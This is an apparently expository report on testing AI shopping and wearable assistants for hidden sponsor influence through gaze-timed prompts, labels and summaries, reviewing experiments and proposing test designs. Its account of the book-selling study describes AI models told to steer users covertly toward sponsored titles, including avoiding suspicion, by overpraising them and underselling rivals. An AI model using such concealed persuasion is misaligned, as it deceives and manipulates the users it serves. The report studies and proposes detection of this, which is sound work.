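An assistant that tracks gaze could leave the shelf as it is and control only when it speaks. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tested this use of timing with moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250, the computer removed both answers and prompted the participant to decide.

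Twenty participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. In a repeat with 21 others, who could also answer early, participants chose it in 55.4% of the trials that the computer interrupted. Nobody noticed that their eyes had controlled the timing. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that portable eyewear could one day use the method to time interventions on shoppers.

If a participant didn't meet the viewing rule within three seconds, the computer asked anyway, and the main analysis left those trials out. Newell and Le Pelley (2018) argued that leaving them out could by itself produce the result. To use invented numbers, suppose the timing has no effect, and people already favour the target in 50 of 100 trials and the other answer in the remaining 50. In 20 of the trials where they favour the other answer, they barely glance at the target and the trial times out. If the researchers drop those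 20, people choose the target in 50 of the 80 trials left, or 62.5%.

When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and kept the timed-out trials, the effect on moral choices disappeared. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their effect survived the same check. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, ran the experiment again with 56 students, using moral statements on which a similar group had split almost evenly. Spivey had also worked on the original study. People chose the target 62.7% of the time when the timed-out trials were excluded. In the timed-out trials they chose it 20.2% of the time, as the critics' explanation would predict. With all trials included, the figure was 52.3%, which was statistically significant in a simple test but just short of the usual threshold in a more demanding one that allowed for differences between people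 and between statements.

Careful timing may therefore win a couple of extra choices in every hundred when people are undecided, though even this is uncertain. The dispute also matters for testing an assistant that waits for the user to look at the sponsored coffee before asking, "Shall I add this one to your list?" Users who never look at the coffee never hear the question, and they are the least likely to buy it. The tester must therefore count every user assigned to the timed version, including those who never triggered the question, and compare them with users whom the assistant asks at random moments.

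### The dispute over nudges

One shortcut is to treat a highlight as a nudge and look up the average effect of nudges. The most quoted figure comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 SD. Mertens and colleagues found that food choices responded especially strongly. If 24% of users would choose a sponsored coffee anyway, an effect of 0.43 SD would raise that to about 40%.

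Mertens and colleagues also detected moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied in a letter to the same journal that this bias was the main finding. After correcting for it, they wrote that "no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remains".

A correction can make so much difference because small studies reach statistical significance only when they happen to find a large effect. Suppose a nudge does nothing and is tested many times on two groups of 50 people. A result would need to be at least about 0.4 SD to be significant, so if journals printed only the significant successes, the average published effect would be almost 0.5 SD. The real literature is less extreme because it includes some null results. How much to subtract depends on assumptions about which studies went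 unpublished, which is one reason competent statisticians can disagree so widely about the same 447 effects.

Another way to account for the missing studies is to look at organisations that record all their trials, whatever the outcome. DellaVigna and Linos compared trials in academic journals with those run by government nudge units and found a much larger average effect in the journals. Unpublished failures can explain part of such a gap, but government trials also tend to use different nudges, such as reworded letters, on different people.

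The blog Data Colada objects to averaging the studies because they measure things that have too little in common. Collins, in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, gives the example of a website where the best of several messages got about 30% more people to register than the standard version did. The extra registrations came from fewer than one in a thousand of those who saw it, an effect of 0.05 SD. The same average can include rules that presume consent unless a person opts out, which can change the outcome for people who do nothing. An effect of 0.05 SD would raise the sponsored coffee's share from 24% to about 26%.

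The argument continued in September 2026, when Replication Index reexamined the data. But a better estimate of the average effect would not help someone designing a highlight much. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues argue that no nudge can be expected to have the same effect everywhere, and that researchers should link results to the mechanism behind them. A highlight works partly through attention, so the experiments that manipulated attention are more relevant to it than an average that includes opt-out rules.

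### From the laboratory to a real shelf

Most of the evidence comes from people choosing between two similar snacks on a screen, often in a hurry. In a shop the coffees may differ a lot in price and taste, and the user can take as long as they like.

In both the model and the brightness experiments, attention changes a choice less when the options differ more in value. The table repeats the averaged calculation with θ = 0.3 as the sponsored coffee's value to the user decreases.

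| Value of the sponsored coffee and its rival | Predicted choice with 50% of gaze | Predicted choice with 60% of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 and 6 | 21% | 35% |
| 3 and 7 | 7% | 13% |
| 2 and 8 | 2% | 4% |

The model probably exaggerates all the increases, but the pattern is plausible. An outline will seldom lead the user to choose a coffee they dislike, and it has the most influence when they would be nearly as happy with another packet. This limits the harm in each case, and it also means that testers should report near-ties separately from other choices.

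It is less clear whether extra time protects users. In the brightness experiments, preference mattered more relative to salience the longer the display lasted. But in the model, a careful person has barriers further from zero, which gives a steady bias in gaze longer to add up. With the barriers at 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, choosing between the two equally valued coffees would take almost nine seconds, and a 60% share of gaze would give the sponsored one an 80% chance of being chosen. The outcome depends on whether the highlight keeps attracting the eye. Bright packaging may stop doing so after the first few looks, whereas an outline drawn by glasses can stay on until the user walks away. A builder could make the outline fade after a second or two, though no experiment described here tested that.

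For a rough forecast, suppose the sponsored coffee has a 24% share on a shelf of five and the highlight changes its odds by the same proportion as in the experiments on two options. Its share would then rise to 27% based on the meta-analysis's 54.1%, or to 39% based on the model's 67%. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it comes from experiments that manipulated attention. A rise of three points would still be worth having for a sponsor, since it would mean 30,000 extra packets for every million purchases.

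The effect could be larger than 3 points for reasons unrelated to θ. In the snack experiments, people had already seen and rated every item, but a shopper may never notice some of the coffees. If the outline keeps a user from seeing the half-price sign, the user leaves the cheapest packet out of the comparison. The bright snacks also carried no message, whereas a user who has asked for a recommendation may follow the outline out of trust in the assistant. None of these figures applies directly to earbuds, since a spoken list has no equivalent of glancing back.

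A tester should therefore measure the choice itself in the randomised comparison, rather than use the model to convert a measured change in gaze into sales. Detecting a small effect on choice requires many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 27%, the tester needs about 3,300 users in each condition, and an experiment with 400 in each would usually miss it.

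## Testing labels and descriptions of products and people

An outline that only attracts the eye may lead users to choose the sponsored coffee about three more times in every hundred choices. A label can have more influence because it also gives the user a category ("budget"), a score ("4.6 out of 5") or a reason to buy ("second cheapest of the five"), and it can mislead even when it is true.

Suppose the sponsored coffee costs $9 for 200 grams, and the other four packets hold 250 grams each and cost $7.50, $10, $11 and $12. Labeling the sponsored coffee "second cheapest of the five" would be accurate. But it costs $4.50 per 100 grams, and the others cost $3.00, $4.00, $4.40 and $4.80, so "second most expensive by weight" would also be accurate.

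### Describing books on a sponsor's behalf

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from online bookselling. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each person chose one book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Without promotion, those books should have received about 20% of choices.

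Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. The rest chatted with a shopping assistant that ran on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant showed five books at a time and put the sponsored one first. In the "placement" version, every book kept its catalogue description. In the three "persuasion" versions, the model wrote its own description of each book, under instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored one. One of these versions warned participants that the assistant would promote some products, and marked those products "Sponsored". In another, the model was also told to avoid raising suspicion.

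| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

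Wording changed choices far more than position did. Moving from the search page to a chat that put the sponsored book first added 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points with the sponsored book in the same position. The five models didn't differ significantly.

However, the experiment can't show how much of the 34.4-point increase came from bias toward the sponsor and how much came from the model's descriptions being livelier than the catalogue descriptions they replaced, because no version had the model describe all five books even-handedly.

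Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. They had three other AI models check every description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. Exaggerated praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of unsponsored ones. Claims that a book suited the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, but false claims were only 3 points more common. The models also undersold unsponsored books, whose descriptions were 55 points more likely to include caveats or warnings and 42 points more likely to be flat and give no reason for interest.

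Underselling the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did. This is only an association, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation, and praise was so common that there was little variation to study. It still gives a tester a reason to read the labels on every product, since an assistant could help a sponsor by describing the sponsor's coffee neutrally and labelling a rival's "may taste bitter".

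Glasses would have much less room for this kind of persuasion. The experiment's instructions made the book descriptions the main place to persuade, so they were more like labels than the word "chat" suggests. But people had also told the assistant what they liked, and it could keep arguing in its replies. Descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words more than the others. The model that concealed its persuasion was told to keep the descriptions similar in length, and its sponsored descriptions averaged 29 words more. Its result, about 14 points above chat placement, is the closest of the three to what a short label might do, but the extra 29 words alone are longer than most labels.

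The type of product also matters. Participants chose a free book from thousands of titles, whereas people buying coffee often know which one they like and pay for it themselves. On the other hand, this experiment picked the sponsored books at random, while a real sponsor would try to reach the people most likely to want its product.

### What people noticed and what they kept

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the persuasion was undisclosed, people who noticed bias were right about 80% of the books they named, but the average score was only 17.9% because fewer than one in four participants noticed any.

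Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with disclosure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result doesn't show whether disclosure worked. The undisclosed version ran in January and the disclosed one in February, so differences between the two groups of recruits could also have affected the comparison.

Even with a warning and labels, 60% of people reported no bias. Some may have seen the labels but not considered open sponsorship evidence of bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Disclosure can fail partly because a "Sponsored" label shows which book a company paid to promote, but not which sentences the payment influenced.

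Participants could also give up their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the models had created genuine conviction, but this is generous, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost $7, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so people who were steered to one probably didn't lose much.

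The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. With undisclosed persuasion, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and 5 people switched from the dollar to the book. On the search page, 10 of about 130 switched to the dollar and 5 switched to the book. A tester can use the same method to estimate how many of their choices users would stand by after learning about the sponsor. Offering $1 for a $9 packet of coffee would be a weak test, though, and offering to swap it for any other packet on the shelf would be more informative.

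### Labels in a wearer's view

Experiments with labels in a person's view of the world are rarer, and most simulate the glasses. In *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025), Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues showed 74 people thirteen two-minute videos of a walk through a German city centre. Mixed reality combines virtual objects with a real scene. Every video included directions, the weather and local information. Twelve also had a dark pattern, a design that tricks or pressures users, applied to a restaurant, a passer-by or a passer-by's shoes.

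Some of the dark patterns were labels, such as "These shoes would look great on you!" and the words "She likes you" beside a woman surrounded by hearts. Others went beyond labels. In one video, the glasses added the shoes to the wearer's shopping basket without asking, and in another they hid a passer-by's face until the wearer paid for an upgrade.

All twelve designs made people less comfortable and less willing to use the glasses, and increased reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. On a seven-point scale, intention to use the glasses averaged 4.67 for the plain video, 3.64 for the emotional appeals, and 3.14 for the designs that demanded payment or registration. People reacted especially badly to the shoes in the basket and the hidden face. They showed relatively little resistance to "She likes you", and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that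 flattery may be more dangerous for that reason.

The warning is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether anyone would have bought the shoes or approached the woman. It does show that complaints are a poor measure of influence, since people may object least to the labels they enjoy. The plain video had no label on the shoes or the passers-by, so some of the discomfort may have come from having any label there, whatever its wording.

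For *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality* (2023), Wang, Lee and colleagues built a virtual street to test manipulative designs. They explain that testing on a real street could endanger participants and would break their university's ethics rules. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, more people agreed to share personal data when virtual menus appeared behind objects such as a street light.

A food shop is a safer place for a live test. *Trends of Augmented Reality for Agri-Food Applications* describes an experiment by de Amorim and colleagues in which shoppers wore a headset. When they pointed at a packet of battered fillet, a virtual person in a suit appeared, holding the product and talking about it. This made them more inclined to buy, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the virtual salesperson's novelty. *Enhancing consumer sensory science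 approach through augmented virtuality* lists another study in which displaying food in augmented reality made it more attractive and people more likely to buy it. To measure the effect of a label's wording, a tester therefore needs to compare the label with a differently worded one, as well as with no label.

### Labels on people

A misleading label on a coffee mainly harms the buyer and rival sellers, but a label on a person can harm the person labelled, who may not know it is there and so can't correct it.

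Rixen, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *May I Still Define Myself?*, tested what happens when a label contradicts what a person says about himself. Thirty people watched videos of two men introducing themselves at a conference, while simulated glasses displayed each man's name, age, profession and interests. In one video, the label matched what the man said. In the other, the man said he was a bartender or a salesman, but the label read "Unemployed".

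When the participants then reported the second man's job, 14 gave the label's version, 8 gave his own, and 8 gave both. With only 30 people, the true share who would repeat the label could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. Repeating a label also isn't the same as believing it, though if a wearer remembers "Unemployed" and repeats it to a colleague, the harm is much the same either way. Some people may have read the label and missed what the man said, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone noticed the contradiction. Everyone had also seen a practice video in which the glasses were right. The label made no significant difference to how sympathetic the man seemed.

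In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each read one stranger's written statement about weekend plans and judged whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and they earned 50 pence for a correct answer. Accusing a writer of lying put that writer's bonus at risk.

The researchers trained an algorithm that classified 67% of the statements correctly, compared with 46% for people judging without it, which was no better than guessing. The algorithm detected 81% of the lies but also classified 47% of the true statements as lies. One group of judges never saw its prediction and another always did. In the other two groups, judges could pay 5 pence to see the prediction, but in one of these groups, those who paid were refunded and never saw it.

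| Judges | Accused after a "lie" verdict | Accused after a "truth" verdict | Accused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | – | 19% |
| Received a verdict without asking | 40% | 13% | 30% |
| Asked for a verdict but didn't receive it | – | – | 28% |
| Asked for a verdict and received it | 85% | 6% | 58% |

Showing everyone a verdict raised accusations by 11 points, but it also raised the judges' accuracy to 56%. People who had asked for a verdict followed it much more closely, but only about a third of those who had the option asked, and they may differ from everyone else. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because the people who asked were randomly assigned to get a verdict or not. Getting one raised their accusation rate from 28% to 58%.

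Von Schenk and colleagues infer that judges who wouldn't have asked for a verdict ignored the one they were given. The accusation rates are consistent with this. If 31% of judges behaved like those who had asked and the rest accused 20% of the time regardless of the verdict, judges would make accusations after about 40% of "lie" verdicts and 15% of "truth" verdicts. But the same averages could also arise if every judge responded moderately to the verdict, so an operator shouldn't assume that most users will ignore an unrequested warning.

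A larger share of the statements the algorithm flags as lies would also be true where lying is less common. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies and the error rates stayed the same, the algorithm would flag 81 of the lies and about 424 of the true statements, so more than five in six flagged statements would be true.

Judges in this experiment read text by a stranger they never met. Glasses users might be more reluctant to accuse someone face to face, but they could also quietly distrust a person who doesn't know there is anything to explain. The finding about requests is relevant to an assistant's design because a user could easily ask, "Is he telling the truth?"

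### The four-version test

To measure a label's effect, the tester can randomly assign users to see the same item with no label, a neutral label, a true but selective label, or a balanced label. Everything else stays the same, including the label's position, colour and time on display. Researchers already use similar designs to study advertising in chatbots. *LLMAdBench* (2026) keeps the question, answer and advertisement the same and compares placements, with and without disclosure. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) recommends experiments that vary the presence, wording and placement of disclosure labels.

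The following results are invented. Each group has 1,000 users who ask for a good-value coffee. The prices and weights are those given earlier, so the sponsored coffee costs more by weight than the average of the five coffees.

| Label on the sponsored coffee | Chose it | Wrongly thought it cost less than average by weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 30% |
| Neutral: "One of five ground coffees" | 27% | 30% |
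| Selective: "Second cheapest of the five" | 36% | 55% |
| Balanced: "Second cheapest packet, second most expensive by weight" | 25% | 12% |

The neutral label contains only what users can already see, so its 3-point increase estimates the effect of having any label. That increase is within the margin of error, about 4 points for each comparison of choices in the table. The selective label's wording added another 9 points. Leaving out the weight raised the sponsor's share of choices by 11 points compared with the balanced label. The selective label was true, but the last column shows that it led many more people to believe something false. A tester who compared only the first and third rows would find a 12-point effect but couldn't tell whether it came from attention, useful information or the omission.

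The neutral and balanced labels need the most care. "Premium ground coffee" would not be neutral, and a balanced label might put people off if it were much longer than the others. Someone who doesn't know which coffee is sponsored should write the balanced label, using the user's request and the list of facts prepared for the paired-scene test. Several wordings of each type would be better than one. Meinhardt and colleagues used a single design for each combination of dark pattern and target, and acknowledge that their results may partly reflect those designs.

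The tester should then repeat the test on the rivals' labels. The sponsored coffee can keep its neutral label while a rival has no label, a neutral one, "may taste bitter", or a balanced description of its taste. This would detect the kind of underselling the book assistants used. With earbuds, the four versions become silence and three spoken sentences of similar length. Even the neutral sentence directs attention to one product, so it could have a larger effect than a neutral label on a display.

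For labels on people, the tester can use actors with invented biographies. A selective label might read "Sued by a client in 2021", and the balanced version would add that the court dismissed the case. Each actor should appear with every version of the label, but to different users, so that one actor's charm isn't mistaken for an effect of the label. Users could decide whether to hire the person, then report what they believe about that person. The tester should also include some false labels, as Rixen and colleagues did, and count how often users repeat a false claim after the actor has contradicted it.

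A verdict such as "lie" is a prediction, so its balanced version has to include how often such predictions are wrong. Von Schenk and colleagues left their judges to estimate this themselves. A label in their experiment could have read "Possible lie. More than a third of these warnings are wrong." Where only one statement in ten is a lie, most of the warnings are wrong, and an honest label would have to include that. An operator who gets this result should consider whether to show the verdict at all.

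## Testing summaries against what they leave out

A shopper who reads the annotation "second cheapest of the five" can still turn the packet over and check its weight. But a summary often replaces something the user will never go back to, such as an hour-long meeting or 400 reviews, so the user may have nothing to check it against.

Suppose an office team meets to discuss a contract with a new coffee supplier, which is also a sponsor. One user answers email through most of the meeting and then asks their earbuds for a summary. Colleagues made ten statements about the contract. Six were in favour, all for the same reason, that the coffee would be cheaper as long as the office drank at least 60 cups a day. The other four were against, each for a different reason. Nobody can cancel the contract for three years, the machine needs a water pipe that the landlord hasn't approved, the supplier sells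 no decaf, and it delivered late to another branch.

The summary could favour the sponsor without containing a false sentence. It could leave out the three-year term, or put it last, after two sentences about savings. It could omit the 60 cups, which would make a conditional saving sound promised. If a colleague had said she would refuse to sign, "she raised a question about the term" would be true but much milder. "Opinions were divided" would also be true, even if nine people in ten had objected, so it can make a lopsided discussion sound balanced. Errors in captions or translation can also alter the source before the assistant starts to summarise.

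Fact-checking alone will miss most of this. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 news article summaries written by tools built into three web browsers. The researchers used an AI model to split each summary into sentences and compare every sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5% and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. On this test, a summary of the coffee meeting that covered only the savings, with the 60 cups included, would have 100% of its sentences supported.

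### Counting what survives

Suppose the summary keeps three of the ten statements, all in favour of the contract. The share in favour rises from 60% in the meeting to 100% in the summary, a shift of 40 percentage points towards the sponsor.

One such summary is weak evidence of bias. An assistant that picked three statements blindly would pick three in favour one time in six:

6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6

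Over 30 meetings with the same split, blind picking would produce about five summaries entirely in favour and one entirely against, but the average share in favour would stay near 60%. An average of 80% would be very hard to explain by chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, make the same distinction. One system may overstate the positive reviews in some summaries and the negative ones in others, while a second makes errors of the same size that always favour the negative reviews. Their measure, Coverage Parity, detects the second kind of system by averaging the errors over many summaries, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. They tested 13 language models, all now old, on news, tweets and product reviews, and found that almost all overrepresented some groups.

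The 40-point figure assumes that a fair summary would match the meeting's 60%. This standard is called proportional representation, and a three-sentence summary comes closest to it with two sentences in favour and one against. Li and colleagues show why the standard fails when people repeat each other. In their example, two thirds of a set of reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third is spread evenly over four topics. A proportional summary has to repeat the praise and drop some of the complaints.

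Their alternative, Equal Coverage, is based on the chance that a randomly chosen summary sentence reflects a randomly chosen statement from one side. In a fair summary, that chance is the same for both sides. In the coffee meeting, any sentence about savings reflects all six statements in favour, whereas a sentence about decaf reflects only one of the four against.

| Sentences in the summary | Share in favour | Coverage of statements in favour | Coverage of statements against |
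|---|---|---|---|
| Three on savings | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two on savings, one objection | 67% | 67% | 8% |
| One on savings, two objections | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| One on savings, all four objections | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last summary satisfies Equal Coverage exactly, although only a fifth of its sentences favour the contract. The second summary scores best on proportional representation, but it repeats the price and leaves out three objections.

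Equal Coverage has weaknesses too. It gives a late delivery the same weight as a three-year commitment, so the tester still has to decide which points matter for the user's request. The last summary could also leave the user thinking that most colleagues opposed the contract. Adding "Six of the ten comments were in favour, all because of the price" can correct that. It would also help to say how many people made those six comments, since one colleague could have made them all.

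Points that only one person raises need particular attention. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and contributors reported whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) identifies a document's place in the input, its length and its use of emotionally arousing words as further possible sources of bias. In a meeting, the equivalents might be who spoke first, who spoke longest and who sounded most upset.

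### False balance and the pull of the majority

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two ways of summarising a discussion. They showed 144 people simulated online threads with either a written summary of the arguments or the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. The percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did.

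In the coffee meeting, leaving out the six-to-four split could mislead the user about what colleagues think, but including it could push the user towards the majority. Neither effect by itself makes a format manipulative. A user who asked "What does everyone think?" needs the count, while one who asked "Is there any reason not to sign?" needs the objections. An assistant that gave the count only when the majority favoured a sponsor would be harder to defend, and a paired-scene test could detect this pattern.

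The threads were artificial and concerned political topics, and people may conform more or less in them than they would among colleagues they know. The experiment also used text on a screen. A spoken summary takes longer to deliver, so an assistant has more reason to compress a disagreement into a phrase like "opinions were divided".

### Comparing the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measures tone most directly. An AI model classified each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the models tested, 26.42% of summaries were classified differently from their source.

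The same work is often quoted as showing that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after reading the original review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, not 32%, in what people said they would do. The researchers also picked examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive.

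Such reversals were rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks the changes down by direction for four models. Between 1.6% and 4.0% of the summaries of Amazon reviews went from positive to negative or the reverse, while 6.2% to 21.2% went from positive to neutral, the most common change. The shopping result shows that a reversed summary can change what people want to buy, but not that a quarter of AI summaries have an effect of that size. Most of the models were also small, and all are now old.

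Xia and colleagues tested newer tools and found that they mostly made news calmer. For 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger, the summary expressed less of it, and summaries almost never added anger to an article that had none. That could help readers who want the facts without the outrage, but the tools toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to the Republicans and only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express praise and hostility differently, which could produce the gap even if the tools have no political preference. Testing the tools on the same article with the parties swapped would help to separate the two explanations.

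Toning down every speaker equally can still favour one side. If everyone in the coffee meeting sounds calm in the summary, "cheaper" loses little, but "I will refuse to sign" may lose its force. Classifying the tone of the meeting as a whole could miss this, because the original and the summary might both be classified as neutral. The tester should compare the tone of each side's statements in the original with their tone in the summary.

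Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries concentrate on the start of a source. They divided each source into thirds and used software to score how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle, which happened in 10.12% of cases in the final version. But people often put their main point first, so a summary that concentrates on the opening may still be a good summary. A better test is to move a statement from the beginning of the source to the end and check whether it still appears in the summary.

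Instructions may not fix these problems. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods of reducing them, including telling the model to be unbiased and summarising each third of the text separately, and none worked for every model and situation. The Oxford Internet Institute reported in July 2026 that AI writing tools systematically changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the posts' meaning.

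### What one-sided summaries do to opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether selection alone changes people's minds. In the study, 2,004 American adults each saw a mock page of search results on one of four topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries drew only on the results, so they gave people no information that the control group lacked.

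The table shows how far people moved towards the summary's position, compared with those who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the practice | 0.25 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intention to do it | 0.09 SD, not significant | 0.21 SD |
| Views on policy | 0.04 SD, not significant | 0.23 SD |

Readers of the two one-sided summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart in attitude, even though both groups had the same twelve results in front of them. This means the average reader of the benefits summary had a better opinion of the practice than about 70% of those who read the harms summary.

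The effects on intentions and policy views were smaller and less consistent. The harms summary seems to have had a larger effect than the benefits summary, but the differences were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that warnings are more persuasive. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top changed attitudes by a further 0.10 SD for benefits, which could be chance, and 0.17 SD for harms. The move had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

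The control group saw no summary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of seeing some points twice, in a prominent box. Adding a group that saw a balanced summary would have separated the two. Xu and colleagues also measured opinions straight after people had looked at a page they couldn't click on. With earbuds, the effect could be larger because there is no page of results beside the summary, or smaller because the user was at the meeting and remembers some of it.

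A summary can also change opinions when nobody asked for a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 people accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia text, and others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's default summaries left readers 0.14 SD more liberal on related issues than the Wikipedia text did. Summaries deliberately written from a liberal perspective moved readers 0.28 SD, and conservative ones moved them 0.13 SD in the other direction.

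The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. However, the 0.14 SD is measured relative to Wikipedia's account, which may have a slant of its own. The result shows that the choice of wording and emphasis among true facts can influence opinions, but it doesn't show which account was closer to neutral. For the coffee meeting, the tester has a better baseline, because the recording contains what everyone said.

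### Whether the summary comes before the source

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people on shopping summaries. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a baby changing table and garbage bags for a friend. They rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four user reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers had edited Amazon's AI summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, for example by changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up".

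Whichever source people saw first strongly influenced their judgments, but only the reviews could displace an opinion people had already formed from the other source. Reviews changed ratings by about the same amount whether they came first or second. Adding up the fitted model's terms shows that an AI summary shifted ratings by an average of 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, though people who already liked a product from its description had less room to like it more.

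This suggests that an assistant should give people some of the source before the summary. This is easy on a phone, where two representative reviews could appear above the summary. It is less practical after an hour-long meeting, but the assistant could play a short clip of the strongest objection through the earbuds before summarising the rest.

The experiment was biased in favour of the reviews. The edited summaries were uniformly glowing or damning, and when one contradicted four customers, participants may have concluded that the summary was wrong. The reviews were also often longer and more vivid. A moderate summary that left out one important complaint would give the user less reason to doubt it, and its influence might be harder for reviews to override.

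People ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. However, a person could reasonably find the reviews more helpful even if the summary came first and caused the larger change. The gap is still a good reason for testers to measure users' decisions as well as asking what influenced them.

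### Running the test

First, two people who haven't seen the summary go through the recording of the coffee meeting and list every claim, along with who made it, which side it supports and any condition attached to it. They merge repeated claims but note how many people made each one. They also mark which claims someone deciding about the contract would need, and settle their disagreements before going further. The list should come from the recording, not the assistant's transcript, because otherwise a remark that the assistant's microphone missed would be absent from both the list and the summary, and nobody would notice.

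Next, the tester marks each claim as kept, kept without its condition, or missing, and checks the summary for anything that nobody said. Completeness and favouritism need separate scores, because a summary could include every fact about the coffee contract and still favour the supplier through its wording. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) reports an evaluation in which three people with Swiss legal training read court-case summaries written for readers such as a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. They rated how well each summary covered the key facts and the legal reasoning, and separately judged whether it favoured a particular party.

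People who don't know about the sponsor should then compare the tone of each surviving claim with the original. On a contested subject, the tester should recruit them from both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes judging neutrality by whether people who disagree with each other both approve of an answer. One person's complaint of bias is weak evidence. When participants in that study disliked an answer, they called it one-sided 60% of the time if it presented a single side and 45% of the time even if it was meant to be balanced.

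None of these checks shows whether the summary changes a decision. To find out, the tester randomly assigns people to hear the whole recording, the assistant's summary or a balanced summary, then asks whether they would sign the contract and what they know about it. The following results are invented and assume 300 people in each group.

| What people heard | Would sign | Knew about the three-year term |
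|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 48% | 82% |
| Assistant's summary, three statements in favour | 66% | 6% |
| Balanced summary | 50% | 76% |

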